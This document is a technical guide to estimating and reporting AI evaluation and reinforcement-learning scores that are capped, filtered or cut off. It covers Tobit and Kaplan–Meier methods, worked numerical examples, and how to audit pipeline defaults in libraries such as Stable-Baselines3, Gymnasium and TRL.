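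Tobin's model assumes a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, part of which is hidden behind the bound. For scores capped at b, the likelihood is the product of these factors:

- φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ for each score y below b
- 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ) for each score at b

The first is the normal density at the observed score. The second is the probability of a raw score at or above the bound, because we know only that a capped score's raw value was in that range. If there is also a lower bound a, each score at a contributes a factor of Φ((a − μ)/σ), as in *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026). The estimates are the values of μ and σ that maximize the product.

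The running example of 10,000 normal scores capped at 1 shows why this works. Since 6.68% of the scores are at the cap, the cap must lie 1.5 standard deviations above the original mean, so μ + 1.5σ = 1. The scores below the cap average 0.672, which for a normal distribution cut at that point equals μ − 0.139σ. Solving the two equations gives σ = 0.20 and μ = 0.70, the original values. After capping, the mean of all 10,000 scores was 0.694.

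To compare models or prompts, the analyst replaces μ with a formula that depends on them. Amemiya also cites Greene's result that, if the explanatory variables are normally distributed, capping multiplies a least-squares slope by the share of scores that aren't at the bound. With 20% of scores at the cap, a measured slope of 0.08 would mean a true slope of 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. Amemiya warns against relying on this shortcut when the variables aren't normal.

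The Tobit mean describes the hidden scores, not the recorded ones. The documentation of *QuantileMix* (2026), a Python package, makes this distinction and adds that a successful fit doesn't establish that the hidden scores are normally distributed. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) offers a formal check, but no test can directly examine the shape of the distribution beyond the bound.

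The method gives a meaningless answer if there were no scores beyond the bound to recover. In the earlier rubric, 17% of responses score 1 because they pass all five criteria. Solving the same two equations for the rubric's scores gives a mean of 0.73 instead of the true 0.70, because the model includes scores above 1, which the rubric cannot award.

The same principle works without a normal distribution. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) describes models trained to predict measurements, some of which are censored, meaning they are known only to lie beyond a limit. One test used data on how strongly chemicals block hERG, a channel in heart cells. Training on the probability of the whole range beyond the limit gave a loss of 0.823 on censored labels, compared with 1.356 when a single value was filled in for each and 2.076 when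 they were dropped. On exact labels, the typical error was 0.625 when censored labels were dropped and 0.655 when the model trained on the whole range, a small difference for three training runs each.

### Dropped scores

If a filter removes scores above b, each remaining score x contributes a density divided by the probability of passing the filter:

[φ((x − μ)/σ) / σ] / Φ((b − μ)/σ)

If the filter removes scores below a, the divisor is 1 − Φ((a − μ)/σ). Amemiya shows that the Tobit likelihood is this truncated likelihood multiplied by the probability of getting the observed number of scores on each side of the bound. Without a count of the dropped scores, that probability can't be calculated, so the estimate must rely entirely on the shape of the distribution of the remaining scores.

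How much this matters depends on the filter's cutoff. The table gives the large-sample standard error of the estimated mean for the running example, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Data from 10,000 raw scores | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| All raw scores | 0.0020 |
| Capped at 1 | 0.0020 |
| Scores above 1 dropped, number unknown | 0.0027 |
| Scores below 0.8 dropped, number known | 0.0034 |
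| Scores below 0.8 dropped, number unknown | 0.028 |

Capping scores at 1 barely reduces precision. A filter at 0.8, such as one that selects training data, removes 6,915 scores. The mean is still easy to estimate if the log records how many were removed. Without that count, the standard error is eight times as large, and the 3,085 remaining scores are compatible with anything from about 4,600 to 9,900 removed ones.

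The last figure in the table depends most on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The mean is 0.70, so a filter at 0.8 leaves only part of the upper half of the distribution. If the lower half has a long tail of very bad responses, an analyst cannot detect it from the remaining scores.

### Stopped runs

The usual method for runs that stop at different times is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates the share of runs still unsolved at each point in time without assuming a particular distribution of solution times.

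Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It solves four of them, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours. Two runs stop unsolved after 4 and 6 hours, and the remaining four stop unsolved after 10. Whenever the agent solves a task, the estimator multiplies the share still unsolved by the fraction of current runs that remain unsolved:

| Hour | Runs in progress just before | Event | Share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
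| 2 | 10 | 1 solved | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 solved | 0.900 × 8/9 = 0.800 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 stopped | 0.800 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 solved | 0.800 × 6/7 = 0.686 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 stopped | 0.686 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 solved | 0.686 × 4/5 = 0.549 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 stopped | 0.549 |

The estimated share solved by 8 hours is 1 − 0.549 = 45%. Counting every stopped run as a failure gives 4/10 = 40%, and dropping the stopped runs gives 4/4 = 100%. The estimate is above 40% because the method in effect assumes that the two runs that stopped early had the same chance of succeeding by hour 8 as the runs that continued. With only ten runs, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so the correction is small compared with the noise.

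A run that ends with a wrong final answer counts as a failure, not as censored. If the agent had submitted wrong answers at hours 4 and 6, the correct estimate would be 40%. Treating those runs as censored would credit the agent with successes it could no longer achieve.

The curve also ends at hour 10. The last four tasks might take the agent 11 hours or be impossible for it, and the data can't show which. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that censored data identify the distribution only over the times that can be observed.

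### When stopping says something about the outcome

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that the time at which a run is stopped is unrelated to the time it would have needed to finish. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) make a similar assumption to score agents' forecasts of their own success, requiring this independence among runs of the same task. Fixed step and compute budgets meet this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not.

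If such a monitor had stopped the runs at hours 4 and 6, the agent might never have solved either task. The true share solved by hour 8 would then be 40%, and the estimate of 45% would be too high. Analysts can't detect this error from the data alone, because the stopped runs have no outcomes to compare with the others. They also need to know why each run stopped.

A budget that developers set in advance can cause the same problem if it varies by task. Suppose easy tasks get 4 hours and hard ones get 10. After hour 4, only hard tasks are still running, so a combined curve would apply their slow progress to the unfinished easy tasks. Separate curves for easy and hard tasks avoid this.

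When every run has the same limit, no correction is needed, and Kaplan–Meier just gives the share of runs solved by each time up to that limit. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, plots the share of runs that succeed within each number of steps and counts unfinished runs as unsolved. It also warns that a low average number of steps doesn't by itself show efficiency, since a failed run can end early.

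A common limit still biases accuracy if the analyst excludes cut-off responses, because hard problems hit it more often.

Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. The model finishes all the easy ones and gets 54 right. It finishes 10 of the hard ones and gets 5 right, and the other 30 responses hit the token limit. If half of those 30 would have been right with more tokens, the accuracy without a limit would be (54 + 5 + 15) / 100 = 74%. Counting all 30 as wrong gives 59%, and excluding them gives 59/70 = 84%.

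Calculating accuracy separately for easy and hard problems corrects this. The model gets 90% of finished easy problems right and 50% of finished hard ones, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 74%. But this works only if finished and cut-off responses to hard problems are equally likely to be right. The finished ones probably come from the easier of the hard problems. If only 30% of the cut-off responses would have been right, the true accuracy is 68%, so the corrected estimate is still 6 points too high.

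Often the limit affects too few runs to matter. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents had four hours to build computer models of living tissue. Only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the limit, and none of 375 with GPT-6 Luna did. If all four had succeeded with more time, Sol's success rate would have risen by only 1.8 percentage points. The agents could check how much time was left, though, so the limit may have shortened some runs that never reached it.

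### Recent uses on AI agents

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used Kaplan–Meier curves to study how long agents keep to a decision. It adapted the marshmallow test, an experiment on delayed gratification. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received 2.

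Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 episodes with eight models. They report that 17.6% ended in an early claim, although their count of 14,025 claims works out to 16.6%. Every agent that kept waiting was censored at step 20, so the survival curves show the ordinary share of agents still waiting, with no correction for censoring. The curves are useful because they show when agents claimed. By the reported rates, about a third of all claims came at the first step, which a final success rate would not show. A regression on the chance of claiming at each step measured the effect of the experimental conditions. Letting agents see each other's choices had almost no effect on the failure rate.

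*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) deals with a harder case, in which a limited budget leaves some outcomes unknown. Before each task, its method predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to succeed. The bound should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. The method adjusts later bounds after each task, but if the budget ends a run before the agent succeeds or reaches the bound, nobody knows whether the bound was correct.

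Suppose 10 of 100 tasks need more interactions than their bounds allow, and the budget lets the evaluator follow a random half of the tasks up to their bounds. The evaluator sees about 5 of these 10 misses. Treating the other 50 tasks as hits gives a miss rate of 5%, so the method would make its bounds too tight. Treating them as misses gives 55%, so the method would make its bounds far too loose. Each task had a 50% chance of being followed, so counting every observed miss twice gives the correct rate, 10%.

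This method, inverse-probability weighting, requires every task to have some chance of being followed as far as its bound, because weighting can't replace observations that never occur. Lotan and colleagues choose which tasks to follow at random, with known probabilities, so stopping is independent of the outcome by design. When they used weighting alone, the bounds it produced were valid but overly cautious. Their full method adds a prediction for the unobserved tasks and a rule for allocating the budget. In experiments on software engineering, information retrieval and instruction following, the full method's bounds were tighter and held at a rate closer to the target.

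Random selection would work for cut-off responses too. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses hit a token limit. An evaluator picks 60 of them at random and lets the model finish, and 36 are correct. The estimate for all 300 is then 180 correct answers. Sampling adds about 2 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall accuracy, and the model has to generate only a fifth of the continuations. The estimate doesn't assume that cut-off responses resemble finished ones.

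### Worst-case ranges

If nobody can continue the runs and the reason for stopping is unclear, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. For right-or-wrong answers, that means counting every missing answer first as wrong and then as right. The difference between the two scores equals the share of answers that are missing. In the example with ten runs, the share solved by hour 8 must be between 40% and 60%.

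The raw values of capped scores also have a known range if the grader has a maximum. In the running example, the 6.7% of scores at the cap had raw values of at least 1. If the grader can award at most 1.2, the raw mean must be between 0.694 and 0.694 + 0.067 × 0.2 = 0.707, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the grader has no maximum, the raw mean has no upper limit.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such ranges for a benchmark that tests whether models know when to act and when to ask for clarification. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, attempted 8,640 tasks, and 185 of its responses remained cut off. The tasks come in matched pairs, and every three pairs form a group. The stricter measures require every answer in a pair or group to be right.

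| Unit that must be right | Missing answers wrong | Complete units only | Missing answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Both answers in a pair | 70.12% | 72.95% | 73.45% |
| All six answers in a group | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

For single answers, the 85% accuracy on complete responses is near the top of the range. It would hold for all responses only if the model had also got 85% of the cut-off ones right, which is doubtful because 149 of those 185 came from the largest of three problem sizes.

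For groups of six, the score for complete units is higher than any set of missing answers could have produced. The 185 cut-off responses affected 144 groups, but 120 of those already contained a wrong answer and would have failed anyway. Excluding all 144 raised the score because it removed mostly known failures.

The range of possible scores can be narrow enough to settle a comparison. On the half of the tasks that every model attempted, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 83.54% and 85.67% on single answers, depending on how many of its missing answers would have been correct. Claude-5-Sonnet had no cut-off responses and scored 87.25%, so it was ahead on these tasks regardless. The range doesn't account for the choice of tasks, and a different sample could change both scores.

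When many responses are cut off, the range becomes too wide to be useful. For Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode run on GSM8K with 512 tokens, it runs from 37.0% to 99.6% if all the cut-off answers count as missing. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by rerunning cut-off responses with higher limits. The last round completed 515 of 577 attempts. Without that round, 700 answers would have been missing, and the range for single answers would have been 8.1 points wide instead of 2.1.

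## How does one check a pipeline's configuration for these steps?

Someone with access to a pipeline's code and logs can check it in six steps:

1. List every place where the code can change a score or drop an item, from the environment to the reporting script.
2. Read the settings that the run actually used, including the defaults.
3. Feed in artificial scores and record what comes out of each stage.
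4. Check that the number of responses generated equals the number used, dropped and failed.
5. Compare the raw scores with the transformed ones, and find out which of them the charts show.
6. Count the reasons why generation stopped.

### Finding the steps

In reinforcement learning, developers often put layers of code called wrappers around an environment. A wrapper can change the rewards or end an episode early, and the innermost one acts first. If a user creates the CartPole task in Gymnasium and prints it, the output lists three wrappers that Gymnasium adds by default. One ends any episode that reaches 500 steps, and the other two only check that the program uses the environment correctly.

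Printing an environment shows its wrappers' names but not their bounds, and a name may reveal little. For example, Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* lists TransformReward, which applies any function the user supplies. The reward scaler in Stable-Baselines3 wraps a set of parallel environments, so printing one of them doesn't show it. Some steps have no setting. Inspect Evals clips the final HealthBench mean to between 0 and 1, but none of its documented parameters controls this.

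Searching the code for words such as "clip", "clamp", "min", "filter", "mask" and "timeout" finds many of the remaining steps, but also matches unrelated to scores. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the logged value `clip_fraction` is the share of probability ratios outside the limits of PPO's ratio clip. Swift, a library for training language models, logs the cut-off rate as `clipped_ratio`. Either value could be zero even if the pipeline clips every reward.

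### Reading the settings of the run

A user's configuration file often omits the settings that matter most. For example, a configuration file on Hugging Face describes a PPO agent trained for 10 million steps on an Atari game. The only setting with "clip" in its name is `clip_range`, which controls the ratio clip. But the file also lists a wrapper that, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, replaces every reward with its sign by default. The agent therefore presumably trained on rewards of −1, 0 and 1, although the file doesn't mention reward clipping.

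The safest record is the configuration that the program prints after applying all defaults and command-line options, along with its library versions. Versions matter because an update can change how the same setting behaves. For example, Gymnasium 0.27 corrected an error in how its reward scaler estimated the discounted reward.

Saved files can also override the configuration. Stable-Baselines3 saves the clipping bound with its reward scaler, and the function that loads the scaler doesn't accept a new bound. If a developer changes the bound from 10 to 5 in the configuration and resumes an old run, the loaded scaler still clips at 10 unless other code changes the value.

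TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning with language models, has similar traps. By default it doesn't mask cut-off responses, according to Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* and Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's documentation. Its default loss is called "dapo", but this only determines how the loss is averaged over tokens. Overlong filtering is a separate setting, and a December 2025 copy of TRL's documentation lists dynamic sampling as unsupported. A configuration that includes "dapo" therefore doesn't show that the run used the filters described in *DAPO*.

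Token limits vary even more. A recipe for reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* allows 32,768 tokens per response. EasyDeL's *grpo config* uses many of the same setting names, but its default is 256. A developer who moved the recipe to EasyDeL and forgot to set the length would probably cut off almost every response.

The table lists some defaults that affect rewards, advantages or stopping. NeMo RL is NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library, documented in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*.

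| Library and version | Setting | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3, code from April 2024 | `clip_reward` in `VecNormalize` | Clips the reward after dividing it by a running scale | ±10 |
| Stable-Baselines3, documentation from June 2026 | `clip_reward` in `AtariWrapper` | Replaces the reward with its sign | On |
| Stable-Baselines3 2.7.1 | `normalize_advantage` in PPO | Standardises the advantages in each minibatch | On |
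| Gymnasium 1.0.0 or later | `NormalizeReward` | Divides the reward by a running scale, without clipping | Only if the user adds it |
| Gymnasium 1.0.0 | `min_reward` and `max_reward` in `ClipReward` | Clip the reward | No bounds |
| Gymnasium 1.0.0 or later | `max_episode_steps` | Ends the episode | 500 for CartPole-v1 |
| OpenRLHF, undated guide | Reward clipping range | Clips the reward | −10 to 10 |
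| NVIDIA NeMo RL 0.6.0 | `source_min` and `source_max` | Clip the reward before rescaling it, if scaling is on | 0 and 1 |
| TRL, Mintlify copy from April 2026 | `scale_rewards` | Divides by the group's standard deviation | "group" |
| TRL, Mintlify copy from April 2026 | `mask_truncated_completions` | Leaves cut-off responses out of the loss | Off |
| EasyDeL, undated | `max_completion_length` | Stops the response | 256 tokens |
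| Inspect Evals, HealthBench 2-A | No setting | Clips the final mean to 0–1 | Always on |

### Testing with artificial scores

Documentation can also be wrong about what a step does. The entry for Gymnasium's reward scaler describes discounted returns at the start as having a mean of 0, but the code never subtracts a mean. Running a few known scores through a step avoids such mistakes. The next table gives the results for the values −100, −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 100, calculated from the rules above. The second row assumes a running scale of 2, and the last row shows a filter that keeps only scores from 0 to 1.

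| Stage | −100 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward scaler in Stable-Baselines3 | −10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Reward clip in OpenRLHF | −10 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Reward scaling in NeMo RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter | Dropped | Dropped | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Dropped | Dropped |

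A test score of 0.5 distinguishes the Atari wrapper from an ordinary clip at ±1, because only the clip leaves it unchanged. If a clip turns 100 into 10, its upper bound is 10. A filter removes the score instead, so if 5 passes and 100 disappears, the bound could be anywhere between them. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds the bound to within 1 point in seven tries.

These tests can expose incompatible settings. *DAPO*'s rewards with soft overlong punishment range from −2 to 1. If a developer used them in NeMo RL and turned on reward scaling with its default range, short wrong answers (−1) and cut-off responses (−2) would both become 0. A long correct answer with a reward of 0.5 would still be penalized for its length, but long wrong answers would not. Setting the source range to −2 to 1 would preserve all the differences.

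A test with single scores misses steps that act on averages or groups. The seven values above average 0.79, so they would not reveal a clip that limits the mean to between 0 and 1, but a batch in which every score is −1 would. For GRPO, a group with rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 100 can show whether a pipeline clips rewards before or after applying a filter like the one in NVIDIA's library, which keeps only prompts whose rewards vary. Clipping to between 0 and 1 sets all four rewards to 1, so a pipeline that clips first then drops the group, while one that filters first keeps it in the batch with four advantages of zero.

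Scalers with running statistics need a longer test. The scalers in Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 have the same default discount factor, 0.99, and the same small constant to prevent division by zero. But Stable-Baselines3 resets its discounted running sum of rewards after every episode, while Gymnasium doesn't reset it if the episode ended only because of the time limit. Suppose an agent always balances the CartPole pole for the full 500 steps and earns 1 point per step. In Stable-Baselines3, the running sum rises from 1 to almost 100 in every episode, and its standard deviation is about 24.5. In Gymnasium, the sum rises once and then stays near 100, so after 100 episodes its standard deviation is only about 3.1. Dividing by these standard deviations turns the same reward of 1 into about 0.04 in Stable-Baselines3 and 0.32 in Gymnasium.

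Artificial scores should not enter the statistics of a real run. Gymnasium has a switch that freezes the statistics, and Stable-Baselines3 has a reward-normalising function that can be called separately without updating them.

### Counting responses and reasons for stopping

Suppose a training step samples 16 responses to each of 210 prompts, 3,360 in total. The log lists 2,048 responses used, 1,152 dropped because their groups had zero variance, and 96 lost when the grader crashed. These add up to 3,296, which leaves 64 responses unaccounted for. That equals four groups, which the sampler may have discarded as surplus once the batch was full.

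A check should count masked responses separately, because they can still affect the group mean while adding nothing to the loss. For evaluations, it should also count attempts, because a retry can replace a failed run without leaving a gap. Comparing the total with the size of the benchmark catches partial runs. For example, the HealthBench command in Inspect Evals has an option to limit the number of conversations, and several of the results Inspect Evals published cover 250 of the 5,000.

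The reasons for stopping are more useful next to the scores. Here is an invented evaluation with 1,000 responses:

| Reason for stopping | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| End marker | 880 | 704 (80%) |
| Stop string | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Token limit | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Time limit | 10 | 0 |

A stop string is a piece of text, such as "Question:", that makes the software end a response so that the model doesn't continue with a new question after answering. The 10% accuracy of these 70 responses suggests that the string also appears in the middle of some answers. Checking only the token limit would not have revealed this problem. If the 70 responses had been right as often as those with an end marker, the overall score would have been 76.6% instead of 71.7%.

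Verma recommends logging reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately where the format permits. In a test of Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a 256-token limit, the average response had 256 reasoning tokens and no answer tokens. Someone who saw only the total length could not tell that the model never began to answer.

In control tasks, the main distinction is between a real ending and a time limit. Stable-Baselines3 combines them into one signal, but its *Vectorized Environments* describes a separate flag for time limits. This flag stays off if the pole in a cart-pole task falls on the same step that time runs out, even though Gymnasium reports both events. The code for the value function shows whether training uses the distinction. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* marks as incorrect any value target that treats both endings alike.

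### Comparing raw scores with the charts

A chart labelled "reward" may show values from before or after any of these steps. In Gymnasium, the wrapper that records episode totals adds up whatever rewards reach it. If an Atari agent collects 40 rewards of 25 points and two of 400, the recorded total is 1,800 when the recorder is inside the wrapper that replaces each reward with its sign, and 42 when it is outside.

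Evaluation code can have the same problem. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* warns that its results include any wrapper's changes to rewards or episode lengths, unless the user adds a recorder called Monitor before any other wrapper. The Atari wrapper also ends an episode whenever the agent loses a life. If the agent in the example had three lives and earned the same number of rewards in each, an evaluation without Monitor could report 14 for a game in which the agent scored 1,800 points.

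A scatter plot of transformed scores against raw scores makes most steps easy to recognise. A clip appears as a flat line at the bound. A running scale appears as a fan of points, because the same raw reward is scaled differently at different times. A filter leaves an empty range if the log includes the scores it dropped. An analyst can count the scores a clip changed by comparing the values immediately before and after it. Comparing raw scores with final ones would also count the changes made by scaling, which affects almost every score.

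### Unreported steps that changed results

In late 2023, Hugging Face added DROP, a reading test with many numerical answers, to its Open LLM Leaderboard. Many models did surprisingly badly. One reason was that the evaluation software treated a full stop as the end of an answer, so a model writing 12.25 was cut off at 12 and marked wrong. Hugging Face explained the fault that December and removed DROP from the leaderboard. Running a made-up answer of "12.25" through the pipeline, or tabulating why each output ended, would have exposed the fault.

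More recent studies have found large effects from other parts of the software. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues that changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Across five engines, one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points. Some of this variation came from default settings that a user could correct, and some from small numerical differences. Verma also scored the same set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses with different rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number, 87.87% when it required a number after a fixed marker, and 54.59% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs.

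A December 2025 update to the HealthBench code in Inspect Evals is a smaller example. In the changelog's sample output, the main score before the update was 1.000, although the mean listed beside it was 0.940. Afterwards both were 0.940. The main score is an average of resampled means, so it should have been close to 0.940 before the update too. According to the changelog, the update ensures correct results when an evaluation runs several times, but the changelog has no explanation for the 1.000. The share of criteria met also changed, so the two outputs may not come from identical data. Even so, comparing the main score with the mean beside it would have revealed that something was wrong.

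### What to disclose

A reader needs the following information to interpret a set of scores:

- the bounds, and whether the pipeline clips or drops the scores beyond them
- the order of operations, including whether a clip acts on each score or on the average
- the share of scores at each bound
- the number of items dropped or failed, with the reasons
- the cut-off rate, the token limit and the score given to cut-off responses

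A description of these steps can be short, for example: "We clipped each score to between 0 and 1 before averaging. Of 1,000 responses, 67 scored exactly 1 and 52 scored exactly 0. The 52 include 40 that we scored as wrong because they reached the 4,096-token limit. We dropped no responses."

No widely used reporting standard seems to list all of these items by name. The paper checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers them only in general terms, as the training and test details needed to understand the results. Verma is more specific about length and recommends reporting the token limit, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop a response.

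Many papers don't report this much detail. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine. A third of the repositories released with the other papers didn't specify the versions of the software they depended on.

An outsider can still check part of the list without the code. A published configuration file and the library's version are often enough to look up the defaults, as with the Atari agent. Many published responses of exactly the same length suggest a token limit, and if the model is public, anyone can test this by rerunning the model with a higher limit.

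A single percentage can reveal dropped problems. With 1,319 problems, accuracy must be a whole number divided by 1,319. Verma's 93.18% fits, because 1,229 / 1,319 = 0.9318. If the evaluation had dropped three wrong answers, the result would have been 1,229 / 1,316, or 93.39%, and no whole number divided by 1,319 rounds to that. A figure with the wrong denominator would still pass this check by chance about 13% of the time. The check works only if each problem is scored 0 or 1 and the model attempts it once.

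The order of operations is harder to find out from outside, and a filter that runs before logging may leave no trace in the published data. Readers depend on the developers to disclose the order and any such filters.
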